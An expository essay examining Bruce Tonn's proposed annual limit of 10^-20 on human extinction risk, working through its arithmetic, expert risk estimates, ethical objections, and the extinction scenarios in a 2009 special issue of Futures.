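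The argument also needs an account of what humanity's unfinished business is. Knutzen separates tasks that make life just from tasks that make it worth continuing. Feeding hungry people may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but the duty to feed people if they exist is not a reason to keep the species going. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be such a reason. The obvious candidate in Tonn's earlier work is settling beyond the solar system, which has a recognisable end. Knutzen has in mind something more open, the further development of human culture. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has had modern science for only a few centuries, so Knutzen thinks this development has barely begun. It has no completion date, which makes it hard to use in a calculation that needs one.

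Maintaining Options is the duty to leave later generations free to choose. Tonn and Tonn describe it as letting them "explore their own paths through time and space". The third principle of 2007 was an early version, which Tonn compared to the advice not to eat your seed corn. He imagined a few humans living in relative bliss on an Earth rich in other species. They could never choose to leave it, because earlier generations had used up the concentrated energy or lost the scientific knowledge needed to do so.

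Tonn based the duty partly on our ignorance of how best to organise ourselves politically, and worked out how long it might take to learn. He supposed that 100 political systems are worth testing, each in 100 trials lasting 300 years. With about 200 countries to run them in, the 10,000 trials would take fifty rounds, or 15,000 years. He also cited an estimate that human cultures could vary in about 10^143 ways, of which history has tried only a few.

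Extinction would end all these options at once, but so might a permanent collapse of civilisation that left survivors. If applied consistently, the criterion should therefore limit the risk of both. Its scope is then closer to Bostrom's wider category of existential risk than to extinction alone.

### An illustration of the arithmetic

The calculations below, which are not Tonn's, illustrate the conditions under which duties like these would produce a limit of 10^-20 a year.

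Begin with Fairness. Suppose society tolerates a risk of 10^-6 a year that one person will die, and that a future life counts as much as a present one. Suppose also that 10^10 people live in each century and that humanity would otherwise last a million years, which is 10^4 centuries. Extinction would then cost

10^10 × 10^4 = 10^14 lives

If we want the expected loss to be no greater than the one we tolerate for a single person, we divide the tolerated risk by the number of lives:

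10^-6 ÷ 10^14 = 10^-20 a year

This resembles the method Kent used to reach 10^-22. It is much stricter than the ordinary rule it starts from. A regulator who allows each person in a city of a million to run a 10^-6 risk of death a year expects one death a year. Under the division above, the expected loss allowed for all of humanity, present and future, is one life in a million years.

The result depends directly on how many future people one counts:

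| Whom the calculation counts | Future lives | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|
| The next two generations | about 10^10 | 10^-16 |
| Everyone in the next 1,000 years | 10^11 | 10^-17 |
| Everyone in the next 100,000 years | 10^13 | 10^-19 |
| Everyone in the next million years | 10^14 | 10^-20 |
| Everyone in the next billion years | 10^17 | 10^-23 |

A thousand-year plan is therefore too short to justify 10^-20 with this argument. Discounting would loosen the limit even more, so the argument supports 10^-20 only if future lives are not discounted. If each year's lives counted for 3% less than the previous year's, the endless future would be worth only about 3 × 10^9 lives today, and the limit would be roughly 3 × 10^-16.

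Unfinished Business suggests a different calculation, because what matters is whether humanity lasts long enough to complete its task. If settling another planet takes 100,000 years and we accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying out first, spreading that chance over the years gives a limit of

10^-6 ÷ 10^5 = 10^-11 a year

This is already far stricter than any industrial standard, but a billion times looser than 10^-20. To reach 10^-20, we would have to accept no more than a 10^-15 chance of failing to finish, or one in a million billion. Very few people demand that much certainty about anything. Allowing more time does not help much. Even if the task took a billion years, the chance of failure could be no more than 10^-11.

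The same method works for Maintaining Options if we interpret the duty as leaving enough time for Tonn's political experiments. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance of failure over 15,000 years gives a limit of about 7 × 10^-11 a year. If we instead counted the options themselves, and each of the 10^143 possible cultures mattered as much as one person's life, we would divide 10^-6 by 10^143 and get a limit of 10^-149. No conceivable evidence could show that a risk was so small. But it is hard to see why losing each culture should count separately, since most of them would never exist even if humanity lasted as long as the universe.

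Of these versions, only the one that counts future lives reaches 10^-20 from fairly ordinary starting points. The other two duties reach it only if we demand near-certainty or count something much more numerous than years. Since Tonn obtained limits at or below 10^-20 from all three, he must have made some demanding assumption in each case. If it was the same assumption, such as a very large number of future people, then the three criteria would essentially repeat one calculation, and their agreement would be little evidence for the limit.

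Some indirect evidence suggests that Tonn began with ordinary risks to individuals, though it does not establish which figures he divided to reach 10^-20. A companion paper, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, also from 2009, generalises an earlier framework that dealt with both human extinction and premature, involuntary deaths from environmental risks. Tonn's 2018 references include a 1991 work by Kelly, presumably the history of the one-in-a-million figure, and the Brookhaven collider safety studies by Busza and colleagues and by Dar and colleagues, but they do not include Kent.

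### Met by chance

In the companion paper in the *Journal of Cosmology*, Tonn extended the framework from humans to other species to judge whether we are meeting our ethical responsibility to prevent massive species extinction. His earlier work explains why he would set a standard for mass extinctions. In 2007 he had argued that the goal was to keep ecosystems functioning, not to preserve every species where it is now, because continents drift, climates change and life has to evolve to keep up. But losing too many species could disrupt the supply of nutrients and oxygen on which everything else depends.

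The resulting standards are again very strict. Tonn concludes that we meet only those for the extinction of humans and the extinction of all life on Earth, and that we do so "by chance, not by design". He finds that we are nowhere near meeting the others.

The second half of that phrase fits everything Tonn had written since 1988. No institution is responsible for keeping the risk of human extinction below a limit, and no government has adopted one. If the risk is low enough, nobody deliberately made it so, and nothing ensures that it will stay low. Life likewise survived the asteroid 65 million years ago without any foresight.

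The first half is harder to reconcile with a limit of 10^-20. Large asteroids strike about every 100 million years. Even if only one in a million of them wiped out humanity, the annual risk from them would be 10^-14, which is a million times the limit and does not include nuclear war or engineered diseases. Tonn may have used a looser standard in the companion paper, whose abstract gives no figure. He may also have meant only that humans and life in general have not died out, while many other species have. But our survival so far does not show that the risk has been below 10^-20, since we would very probably also have survived a much higher risk.

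His later papers do not suggest that humanity is well within the limit. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) begins from the view that many people consider the risk high and intolerable. It again uses fairness and maintaining options, alongside a "no regrets" perspective. Tonn and Tonn describe a widespread belief among futurists and others that the risk is substantial. In the companion paper, Tonn acknowledges that much work remains before anyone can estimate the probability of massive losses of human life, or of mass extinctions, over the next thousand years.

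## Does a limit of 10^-20 make sense?

A limit of 10^-20 a year is open to four objections: humanity cannot meet it, nobody could tell if it had, the duties Tonn describes do not lead to that number, and people who are never born may have no claim on us. The third objection is the hardest to answer.

### How far away is the limit?

Humans have never died out, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked instead from how long humans have survived. Fossils show that Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes threatened the species at a constant annual rate μ, its chance of lasting t years would be

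e^(-μt)

If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower than that. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, which makes a lower risk likely but not certain. If we count from the origin of the genus Homo two million years ago, an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 gives the same 10% chance of survival.

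The true risk could be far below these ceilings, but we cannot tell how far from the survival record. Our species would have had a 99.8% chance of reaching its present age if the annual risk were 10^-8, and a practically 100% chance if it were 10^-20, so having survived gives us almost no reason to believe one figure rather than the other. Humanity would need to have survived for about 2 × 10^20 years, some 17 billion times the age of the universe, before the 10% test could lower the ceiling to 10^-20.

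This method could be biased because only survivors can study their own fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways a species might come to do science. In the simplest model, the bias raises their upper limits by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes serious only if scientific observers almost never appear early in a species' history, which they find implausible.

A more basic problem, according to Baum (2022) in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, is that the method assumes the risk has stayed constant, even though modern civilisation is very different from the societies that survived the last 200,000 years. A disease can now travel by plane, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Baum considers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, and collapse is probably much more likely. Still, if Baum is right,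 even the natural risk of extinction could be higher today than the fossil record suggests.

Asteroids are the natural danger that scientists understand best. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, which leaves about a 1 in 120,000 chance that one hits the Earth in the next century, or roughly 8 × 10^-8 a year. Most such impacts would probably leave survivors, but to keep within Tonn's limit, no more than one in eight trillion could cause extinction.

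Human technology adds to the natural risk. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper bound for all natural causes. It would also have been about 3 × 10^16 times Tonn's limit.

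### What do experts estimate?

In July 2008, a year before Tonn's paper, people attending a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford guessed at the chance of human extinction before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median answer of 19%, or about 0.23% a year. Participants gave the highest chances to technologies that did not yet exist, with medians of 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons built by molecular nanotechnology and 2% for an engineered pandemic, against 1% for nuclear war. They rated nuclear terrorism the least likely cause on the list, at 0.03%, but even that is about 3 × 10^-6 a year.

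Sandberg and Bostrom ran the survey informally and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also likely to worry about them more than most people do.

Later estimates are mostly lower, but not by much on this scale. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament between experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, with more than half of that risk due to AI. Ord's figure covers more than extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins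 mention criticism that his estimates for engineered pandemics and climate change are too high.

Recent surveys have focused on AI. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without setting a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A slightly reworded version of the question got a median answer of between 40% and 60% from people who had attended a public event on the subject at Harvard, so results can differ about tenfold depending on who is asked.

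*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the newest figures, from a panel of AI experts polled in May and June 2026. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert expects a 15% chance that by 2100 a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Extinction would normally have to be less likely, because most of these catastrophes would leave survivors.

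| Estimate | As stated | Per year | Multiple of 10^-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, from the survival of the genus Homo | below 1 in 870,000 a year | below 1 in 870,000 | up to 10^14 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | about 1 in 7,800 | 10^16 |
| Experts in the same tournament | 6% by 2100 | about 1 in 1,300 | 8 × 10^16 |
| Ord, 2020 (existential catastrophe) | 1 in 6 in a century | about 1 in 550 | 2 × 10^17 |
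| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | about 1 in 440 | 2 × 10^17 |

None of the forecasts is a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the risk from AI at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Still, even the superforecasters' guess would have to be 10^16 times too high for humanity to be within Tonn's limit.

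This makes it very hard to defend Tonn's statement that humanity meets its extinction standard by chance. Even a limit of one in a million a year would not make the statement defensible, because the Oxford figure is about 2,000 times higher. If Tonn meant only that extinction has not happened yet, the statement describes the outcome so far, not the risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives drunk driving as an example of wrongly imposing a risk on others, and argues that there is something wrong with it even if nobody gets hurt. By that reasoning, surviving through luck does not mean that humanity has met a safety standard.

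### Could humanity ever meet it?

The best answer to the charge that the limit is impossible is to apply it only to the risks that people add. People choose to impose the risk of a collider or a weapon on future generations, unlike the risk of an asteroid impact. As Kent argued, the risk from a single mechanism could be far below ordinary safety standards, and on favourable assumptions Busza and colleagues put the risk below 10^-21 for the whole life of the Brookhaven collider.

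The total risk might also fall a long way if humans settled other planets, as Tonn hopes. Imagine ten settlements, each with a 1% chance of dying out in any given year. If their fates were completely independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be

0.01^10 = 10^-20

So the limit could make sense for some conceivable civilisations, but only if the risks to their settlements are independent. A war or a hostile AI could spread from one settlement to the next, and a one-in-a-billion annual chance of a disaster that reached all ten would be 10^11 times the limit. Physicists have also speculated that the vacuum of space could collapse into a more stable state, in a bubble that expands at the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. It may be impossible to reduce this risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that such a collapse happens less than once in a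 billion years, which is reassuring by most standards but still allows an annual risk of up to 10^-9.

A single project could keep the risk of human extinction it adds below 10^-20. But Tonn set out to find a limit on the total risk, and a species living on one planet cannot come close to keeping that below 10^-20.

### Could anybody check?

Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a 10^-20 chance of destroying the Earth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we should not accept this as the probability of disaster. It is the probability of disaster if the physicist's argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

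P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe is unlikely, so we give that one in a thousand as well. The true probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report claims. With the physicist's 10^-20 in place of one in a billion, the sum is

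10^-20 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

The answer is still one in a million, and it would be the same if the physicist had declared disaster impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider below 10^-40. On the same assumptions about error, lowering the estimate from 10^-20 to 10^-40 doesn't change the answer either.

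A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although patients' lives depend on them. In 1954 physicists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists' model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

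The collider studies were open to the same kind of error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being mistaken, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, far more than the 2 × 10^-9 a year it was meant to establish. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety reports. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if it had not survived. After correcting for this, they still got a bound below 10^-12 a year, but by then the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years.

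Doubt about the argument behind a risk estimate of 10^-20 can raise the estimate far more than lower it, because it is already so close to zero. A middling estimate could move as easily in either direction. Ord and colleagues calculate that even someone who was 90% sure Ord and colleagues' method was wrong should raise the report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

Another worry is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. This is a good reply if one ranks actions by expected value, but it fails under a fixed limit, because the risks of dropping the pencil and of holding on to it could both exceed 10^-20. To avoid forbidding both, the limit would have to exclude dangers for which nobody can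 describe a mechanism, and regulators would need a rule for identifying those dangers.

Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a safety claim with several independent arguments, so that one still holds if another fails. They praise Mangano and Steven Giddings for doing this in a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. The two argued that any black hole would evaporate, that one which did not evaporate would keep an electric charge and so be detectable in nature, and that a stable, uncharged and dangerous one would long ago have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. On the earlier assumptions of one in a thousand, it would take six such arguments to get the risk below 10^-20, and they would have to be completely independent, which arguments by physicists who share the same background theories are not.

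A probability of 10^-20 is beyond even the experience that lets people handle some tiny probabilities with confidence. Lottery operators, for example, rely on odds of less than one in a million because the draw is simple and they have run it many times. The probability that a fair coin lands heads 67 times in a row is about 7 × 10^-21, and anyone who saw that happen would conclude that the coin had two heads.

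Tonn's best defence is that a limit can be useful even if nobody can prove we are within it, as long as we can sometimes tell when we are outside it. Decisions about risk have always relied on rough figures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the 1986 launch that destroyed it. It also says that tiny probabilities of huge disasters may be a problem in theory, because they would prohibit almost anything, but that the probabilities people now claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

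This is a reason to act on the risks in the table above, but not a reason to choose 10^-20, because the same forecasts would also exceed a limit of 10^-9. In Kelly's comparison with speed limits, Tonn's limit is far below any speed that the speedometer registers, so in practice it would work as a limit of zero. Tonn and Stiefel later used lower and upper probabilities, which show more openly how little anyone knows, but an honest upper probability is unlikely to be below 10^-20.

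### Do the duties imply a number?

Fairness between generations could mean that no generation should hand on more danger than it inherited. For nearly all of human history people inherited only natural risks, which, based on humanity's survival record, were no more than about one in a million a year. This reading gives a limit of around 10^-6, or possibly much lower if we knew more about natural risks. Fairness could also mean that every future life counts as much as a present one. Dividing an ordinary safety limit by 10^14 future lives gives 10^-20. These limits differ by fourteen orders of magnitude, and an appeal to fairness alone is not enough to choose between them.

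The second reading also needs an assumption about how long humanity would otherwise last, and the limit itself affects that. Suppose that 10^8 people are born each year and that humanity keeps to an annual extinction risk of p, with nothing else to end it. It will last 1/p years on average, so 10^8/p people will be born. If we divide a tolerated risk of 10^-6 by that number of lives, we get a new limit of

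10^-6 ÷ (10^8/p) = 10^-14 × p

The new limit is always a hundred trillion times stricter than the risk humanity is running. Meeting it would give humanity an even longer expected future, which would require a stricter limit again, so only a risk of zero satisfies the rule. The calculation produces a positive number only because someone has assumed an end date, such as a million years from now or the end of life on Earth, so the number depends on that date as much as on the duty.

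Nobody knows when humanity will end, and averaging over the possibilities does not solve the problem. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity would otherwise last a million years and a 1% chance that it would last a billion. The expected number of future lives is then about 10^15, nine-tenths of which come from the 1% chance, and the limit falls to about 10^-21. Longer futures lower the limit further. Baum suggests 10^100 years as an example of a very long but finite horizon for moral calculations. With the same number of births each year, that would give a limit of 10^-114.

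The limit can also become looser. Tonn and Tonn worry about falling birth rates, which are down to 1.4 children per woman in Japan and 1.1 in South Korea. They warn that humanity will surely die out if the world average falls permanently below the replacement level of 2.1. If the whole world settled at Japan's rate, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the one before, and all later generations together would contain only about twice as many people as are alive now. The same division then gives a limit of roughly 6 × 10^-17, about 6,000 times looser than Tonn's. Like Kent's method, this would perversely allow greater risks if humanity was already dying out.

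Maintaining Options has a similar gap. Knutsson cites a proposal by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. Hansson then has to explain when they do, which he calls the exemption problem. A duty to keep options open likewise specifies what to protect but not how much risk to permit. Any limit above zero is an exemption, and its size has to be set on other grounds.

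A defender of Tonn could argue that regulators' numbers have no better basis. The one-in-a-million standard for cancer risk derives from a number that Mantel chose arbitrarily. They could add that the exact limit hardly matters, because current estimates of extinction risk exceed every proposed limit from 10^-6 to 10^-23.

That is a reasonable defence of having some limit and of saying that humanity exceeds it. But the exact figure matters a great deal for individual projects, where a limit this strict is most likely to be usable. The main bound for the Brookhaven collider, 2 × 10^-9 a year, is well under a limit of one in a million but exceeds a limit of 10^-20 by a factor of 200 billion. A regulator deciding whether to switch the machine on would need to know which limit to use, and Tonn's three duties don't determine that.

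### Whom would extinction wrong?

The calculation that reaches 10^-20 counts people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Philosophers who write about the ethics of risk more often ask whether we can justify a risk to the people who bear it, and it is not obvious that someone who never exists can bear one.

Kumar (2018) discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community chooses an energy policy that raises its standard of living but leaves nuclear waste underground. Centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, which gives people a disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at about forty. The policy also changes who meets whom and when people have children, so its victims would never have been born under a safer policy. Since their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the policy makes them worse off.

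Kumar argues that such policies can still wrong future people. As a contractualist, he judges conduct by whether we can justify it to each person it affects. People can therefore complain that we were reckless with their lives without showing that they would have been better off had we been careful. This supports Tonn's view that we owe safety to people who live long after us. But the victims in Parfit's case exist. After an extinction there is nobody left to owe a justification to, so only the people it kills seem to have a complaint.

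Contractualists also usually compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an extinction has much the same personal complaint as someone who faces the same chance of dying in a factory explosion. The complaint may be somewhat stronger, because extinction would also end the person's hopes for their children and their work, but it is not 10^14 times stronger. A contractualist version of Fairness would therefore probably produce a limit close to the ordinary one for individuals.

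One version of contractualism could support a much stricter limit. Ex ante contractualists judge a risk by the chance of harm each person faces beforehand, while ex post contractualists judge it by the harm the eventual victims suffer, so a victim's complaint is no weaker just because the harm was unlikely. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view as worth taking seriously but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. A vaccine given to a billion people may well kill somebody, and that person's complaint is about a death rather than a tiny chance of one. An ex post contractualist could be extremely strict about extinction, but would have to explain why the same strictness does not rule out vaccines.

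Knutsson agrees with Tonn that a greater benefit to somebody else is not enough to justify imposing a risk. He thinks imposing a risk is worst when the harm would be severe, when the people at risk have not consented, and when others make the decision and get the benefit. He is especially critical of risking severe harm for a "pure benefit", one that does not relieve anything bad. For example, a driver may be justified in speeding, and so slightly raising the risk to pedestrians, to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not to intensify somebody's pleasure.

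Knutsson applies this to measures against extinction. Creating a happy person may be an example of a pure benefit, since nobody was suffering from that person's absence. So we should be reluctant to expose anyone to a risk of extreme suffering to ensure that future people exist. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. This is awkward for Tonn, because the future Tonn most wants to protect is space settlement, and writers on that risk list large-scale space settlement among the things that could make it worse.

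A very strict limit could also become an excuse for harsh policies. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the concern that leaders might use the danger of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian government. If humanity exceeds its limit by a factor of 10^17, almost any measure that reduced the risk could look justified. Tonn's earlier view that popular consent does not make a government legitimate adds to this concern.

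Tonn can answer part of this. Preventing extinction is only one of the obligations he recognises. Tonn and Tonn also include leaving sustainable societies and protecting what is essential to being human, and either obligation could rule out a brutal way of surviving. The Unfinished Business criterion does not require a victim. Some of Knutsson's conclusions also depend on giving suffering special weight, and he doubts that positive value exists, which many people would reject.

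The case for a strict limit does not depend on counting the unborn. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, almost none of whom would have agreed to the risk, and the people who created the danger might well have been the ones who stood to gain from it. Knutsson considers these features the most objectionable. The limit is about 10^-15 a year if we add up those deaths, as Kent did, but closer to one in a million if we consider each person's complaint separately.

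## What did the 2009 Futures special issue on human extinction contain?

Tonn, who proposed the 10^-20 limit on extinction risk, edited a special issue of *Futures* with Donald MacGregor later in 2009 about the ways extinction could happen. The issue fills about a hundred pages, and Tonn wrote or co-wrote roughly a quarter of them. About half the papers describe imagined ways humanity might end. The rest include a review of past disasters, a scheme for classifying risks and a survey of public beliefs.

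According to an AI-generated abstract of Tonn and MacGregor's editorial, the papers cover nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions. They argue that the last humans would be difficult to kill, but that several dangers might combine in unlikely ways to kill them. A forecaster who estimates each danger separately may count neither nuclear war nor a pandemic as a cause of extinction because they expect some people to survive each, even though a pandemic could kill the survivors of a nuclear war.

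### Stories instead of estimates

The issue included *Human extinction scenario frameworks* by Tobin Lopes and colleagues (2009), which presents the first framework for writing extinction scenarios, according to the editorial's abstract. In futures studies, a scenario is a written narrative that leads from the present to a possible future, which its author need not think probable. A framework usually sets out the main factors a writer should consider, so that readers can compare scenarios. Lopes and colleagues were interested in factors that could drastically affect whether the planet can sustain life. They admit that the subject is dark, but think it useful for learning how to change "before catastrophe strikes".

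Writing a story forces an author to work out what happens after the first disaster, while estimating a single percentage does not. But every added event makes the whole story less probable, even though it often makes it more convincing. Baum and Tonn (2015) wanted a more practical focus when they introduced a second special issue of the journal in *Confronting future catastrophic threats to humanity*.

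Two of the 2009 papers supply background for the stories. In *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events*, Carpenter and Bishop (2009) look to the past for the kinds of interacting events that human extinction would require. In *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth*, Coates (2009) proposes a scale of devastation based on deaths, a timeframe running from now to the end of the Earth, and a set of questions for policymakers. Joseph Coates had been working on the subject for decades. According to a bibliography from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he and others wrote *Risks to Humankind* in 1979 for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress.

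Coates wanted to get past the hype that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought the real potential for global catastrophe was in geophysical and celestial events, and he complained that people neglected their timing and how to prepare for them. His timeframe helps with that, because a danger a billion years away requires different action from one that could arrive next year. The scale is less helpful for extinction. If it counts only deaths, it barely separates extinction from a disaster with a few thousand survivors, as is also true of HSE's limit for industrial accidents.

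### The last death, by the year 3000

*A singular chain of events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009), the editors' own scenario, has three blocks of events. In the first, disasters severely reduce the population within relatively few years. In the second, civilisation and its technology regress and more people die. In the third, global environmental events occur that the remaining humans are unprepared to handle. The last human dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000. Oak Ridge, Tonn's former laboratory, lists the paper among its research and names the US Department of Energy's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy as its sponsor.

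No block has to kill everybody. The second does the most to make the story plausible, because it turns an environmental change that a modern society might survive into one that its descendants cannot. The probability of the whole chain is

P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Multiplying the three probabilities as if the events were independent would give too small a number, because a population crash makes a regression much more likely. As an illustration, if the first block has a 1% chance of happening in the next thousand years, civilisation then has a 50% chance of regressing, and the survivors then have a 1% chance of meeting something fatal, the combined probability is 5 × 10^-5. Averaged over the thousand years, that is 5 × 10^-8 a year, or five trillion times Tonn's limit.

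The best reason to doubt the third block is that our ancestors lived for at least 200,000 years in small groups without modern technology. According to the fossil evidence that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used, humans probably had no more than about a 1% chance of dying out from natural causes in any thousand years. Survivors of a collapse might do as well, or they might do worse because they would have lost the skills of hunter-gatherers and would inherit a damaged planet. Death by asphyxiation suggests that the air becomes unbreathable, which no human population has ever faced.

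A society that watched only the annual risk of extinction would also notice a decline like this one too late. Early on, the chance that the last person dies in a given year could stay very close to zero for centuries, even after the decline had become irreversible. A useful limit would have to cover the chance of starting such a decline as well as the chance of the last death.

### Faster and slower endings

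The quickest scenario, in Carpenter and Bishop's *The seventh mass extinction* (2009), runs from 2010 to about 2080. It starts with global warming, which brings famine, flooding and wars over resources. Increased terrorism and a new world order then lead to the release of a series of deadly engineered organisms. Finally, an object from space hits the Earth, causing earthquakes, tsunamis, more famine and eventually glaciation.

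The last step is a remarkable coincidence. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits Earth about once in 100 million years, an annual probability of about 10^-8, so the chance of an impact in a given seventy-year period is about 1 in 1.4 million. A smaller object might be enough to kill a weakened population, and these arrive more often. Even with the larger asteroid, the scenario stays within Tonn's limit only if the chance that the earlier disasters have happened and the impact then kills everyone left is below one in a trillion. A scenario that few readers would consider likely could therefore exceed the limit by a wide margin.

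Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, tries to avoid such coincidences. She thinks humans are much more resilient than people imagine, and that almost no single event could wipe them out unless the planet burst. Her scenario instead unfolds over 150 years through linked trends, including climate change, which people make worse through apathy, inefficiency and political calculation. Everything in it is already known today, at least in theory, and it involves no radical break with the present. She concedes that 150 years may seem unrealistically short, but she chose it so that she could extrapolate from current facts. Making it fifty years longer or shorter would not affect the story.

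In most of these stories things go visibly wrong long before the end, but Jones (2009), in *Gaia bites back*, supposes that development and progress could continue until the "bitter end". The title refers to the chemist James Lovelock's idea that living things and their surroundings form a single self-regulating system, Gaia. In Jones's scenario, feedback between human activity and natural processes pushes this system, over about 500 years, into a new, stable state that is too hot for people, though below the boiling point of water. If progress can continue until the end, prosperity is no evidence of safety, and a government that waits for signs of decline might act too late.

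The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2009) argues in *Demographic collapse* that humanity could die out in a thousand years without any disaster, by having too few children. Every country in the European Union had a fertility rate too low to sustain its population indefinitely, and he thought cultural globalisation might spread this pattern to everyone else. The United States was an exception, largely because of high fertility among immigrants and unmarried mothers.

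A rough calculation supports his timescale. If the whole world had Japan's birth rate, then after 33 generations of thirty years eight billion people would have dwindled to

8 × 10^9 × (2/3)^33 ≈ 12,000

The last person would die some 700 years after that. However, the calculation assumes that nobody responds for a thousand years, and that groups with many children neither grow as a share of the population nor pass on their habits. Bainbridge considers moderate and radical social responses and finds them less than satisfactory. He suggests that the species may survive only by evolving into something no longer human, which would not count as extinction under Tonn's broad definition of Homo sapiens.

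### Two fires

Dennis Morgan, who teaches at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in South Korea, begins *World on fire* (2009) with a question the physicist Stephen Hawking posted online in 2006 about how humanity could last another hundred years. Morgan describes two "fires" that industrial civilisation has lit, nuclear war and global warming.

For the first, Morgan relies on scenarios by the writer Carol Moore, in which a nuclear war starts through accident, aggression, pre-emption or retaliation. Moore argues that the war could not stay limited, because once one country has fired, the others must use their weapons or risk losing them. It would escalate until most of the world's 20,000 warheads were gone. Morgan thinks an accident is the most likely beginning, because the United States and Russia can launch on an unconfirmed warning of attack.

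He supports this with a list of twenty Cold War mishaps compiled by the researcher Alan Phillips. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all twenty was

0.99^20 ≈ 82%

If each of the twenty mishaps had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one was about 82%, roughly the same as surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If the chance was 1 in 10, a war was slightly more likely than not within seven mishaps. This is the formula for cumulative risk, with incidents in place of years. But the 1 in 100 is an assumption that surviving all twenty mishaps does little to test, and not every nuclear war would end in extinction.

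Morgan responds to that last doubt by drawing on Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argues that we should act as though a nuclear war would certainly kill everyone, because if we gambled on there being survivors and were wrong, nobody could correct the mistake. This is relevant to Tonn's question because it implies that no probability of extinction from nuclear weapons is acceptable. That position is workable for nuclear weapons, which governments could abolish, but not for the total risk of extinction, which can never be zero.

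Morgan also takes up Schell's idea of a "second death", the loss of all the generations who would have been born. He hopes future people will thank us for respecting their right to exist. Claiming such a right goes further than Tonn's Unfinished Business criterion, which does not require that anyone be wronged, and it faces the objection that someone who never exists has no rights to violate.

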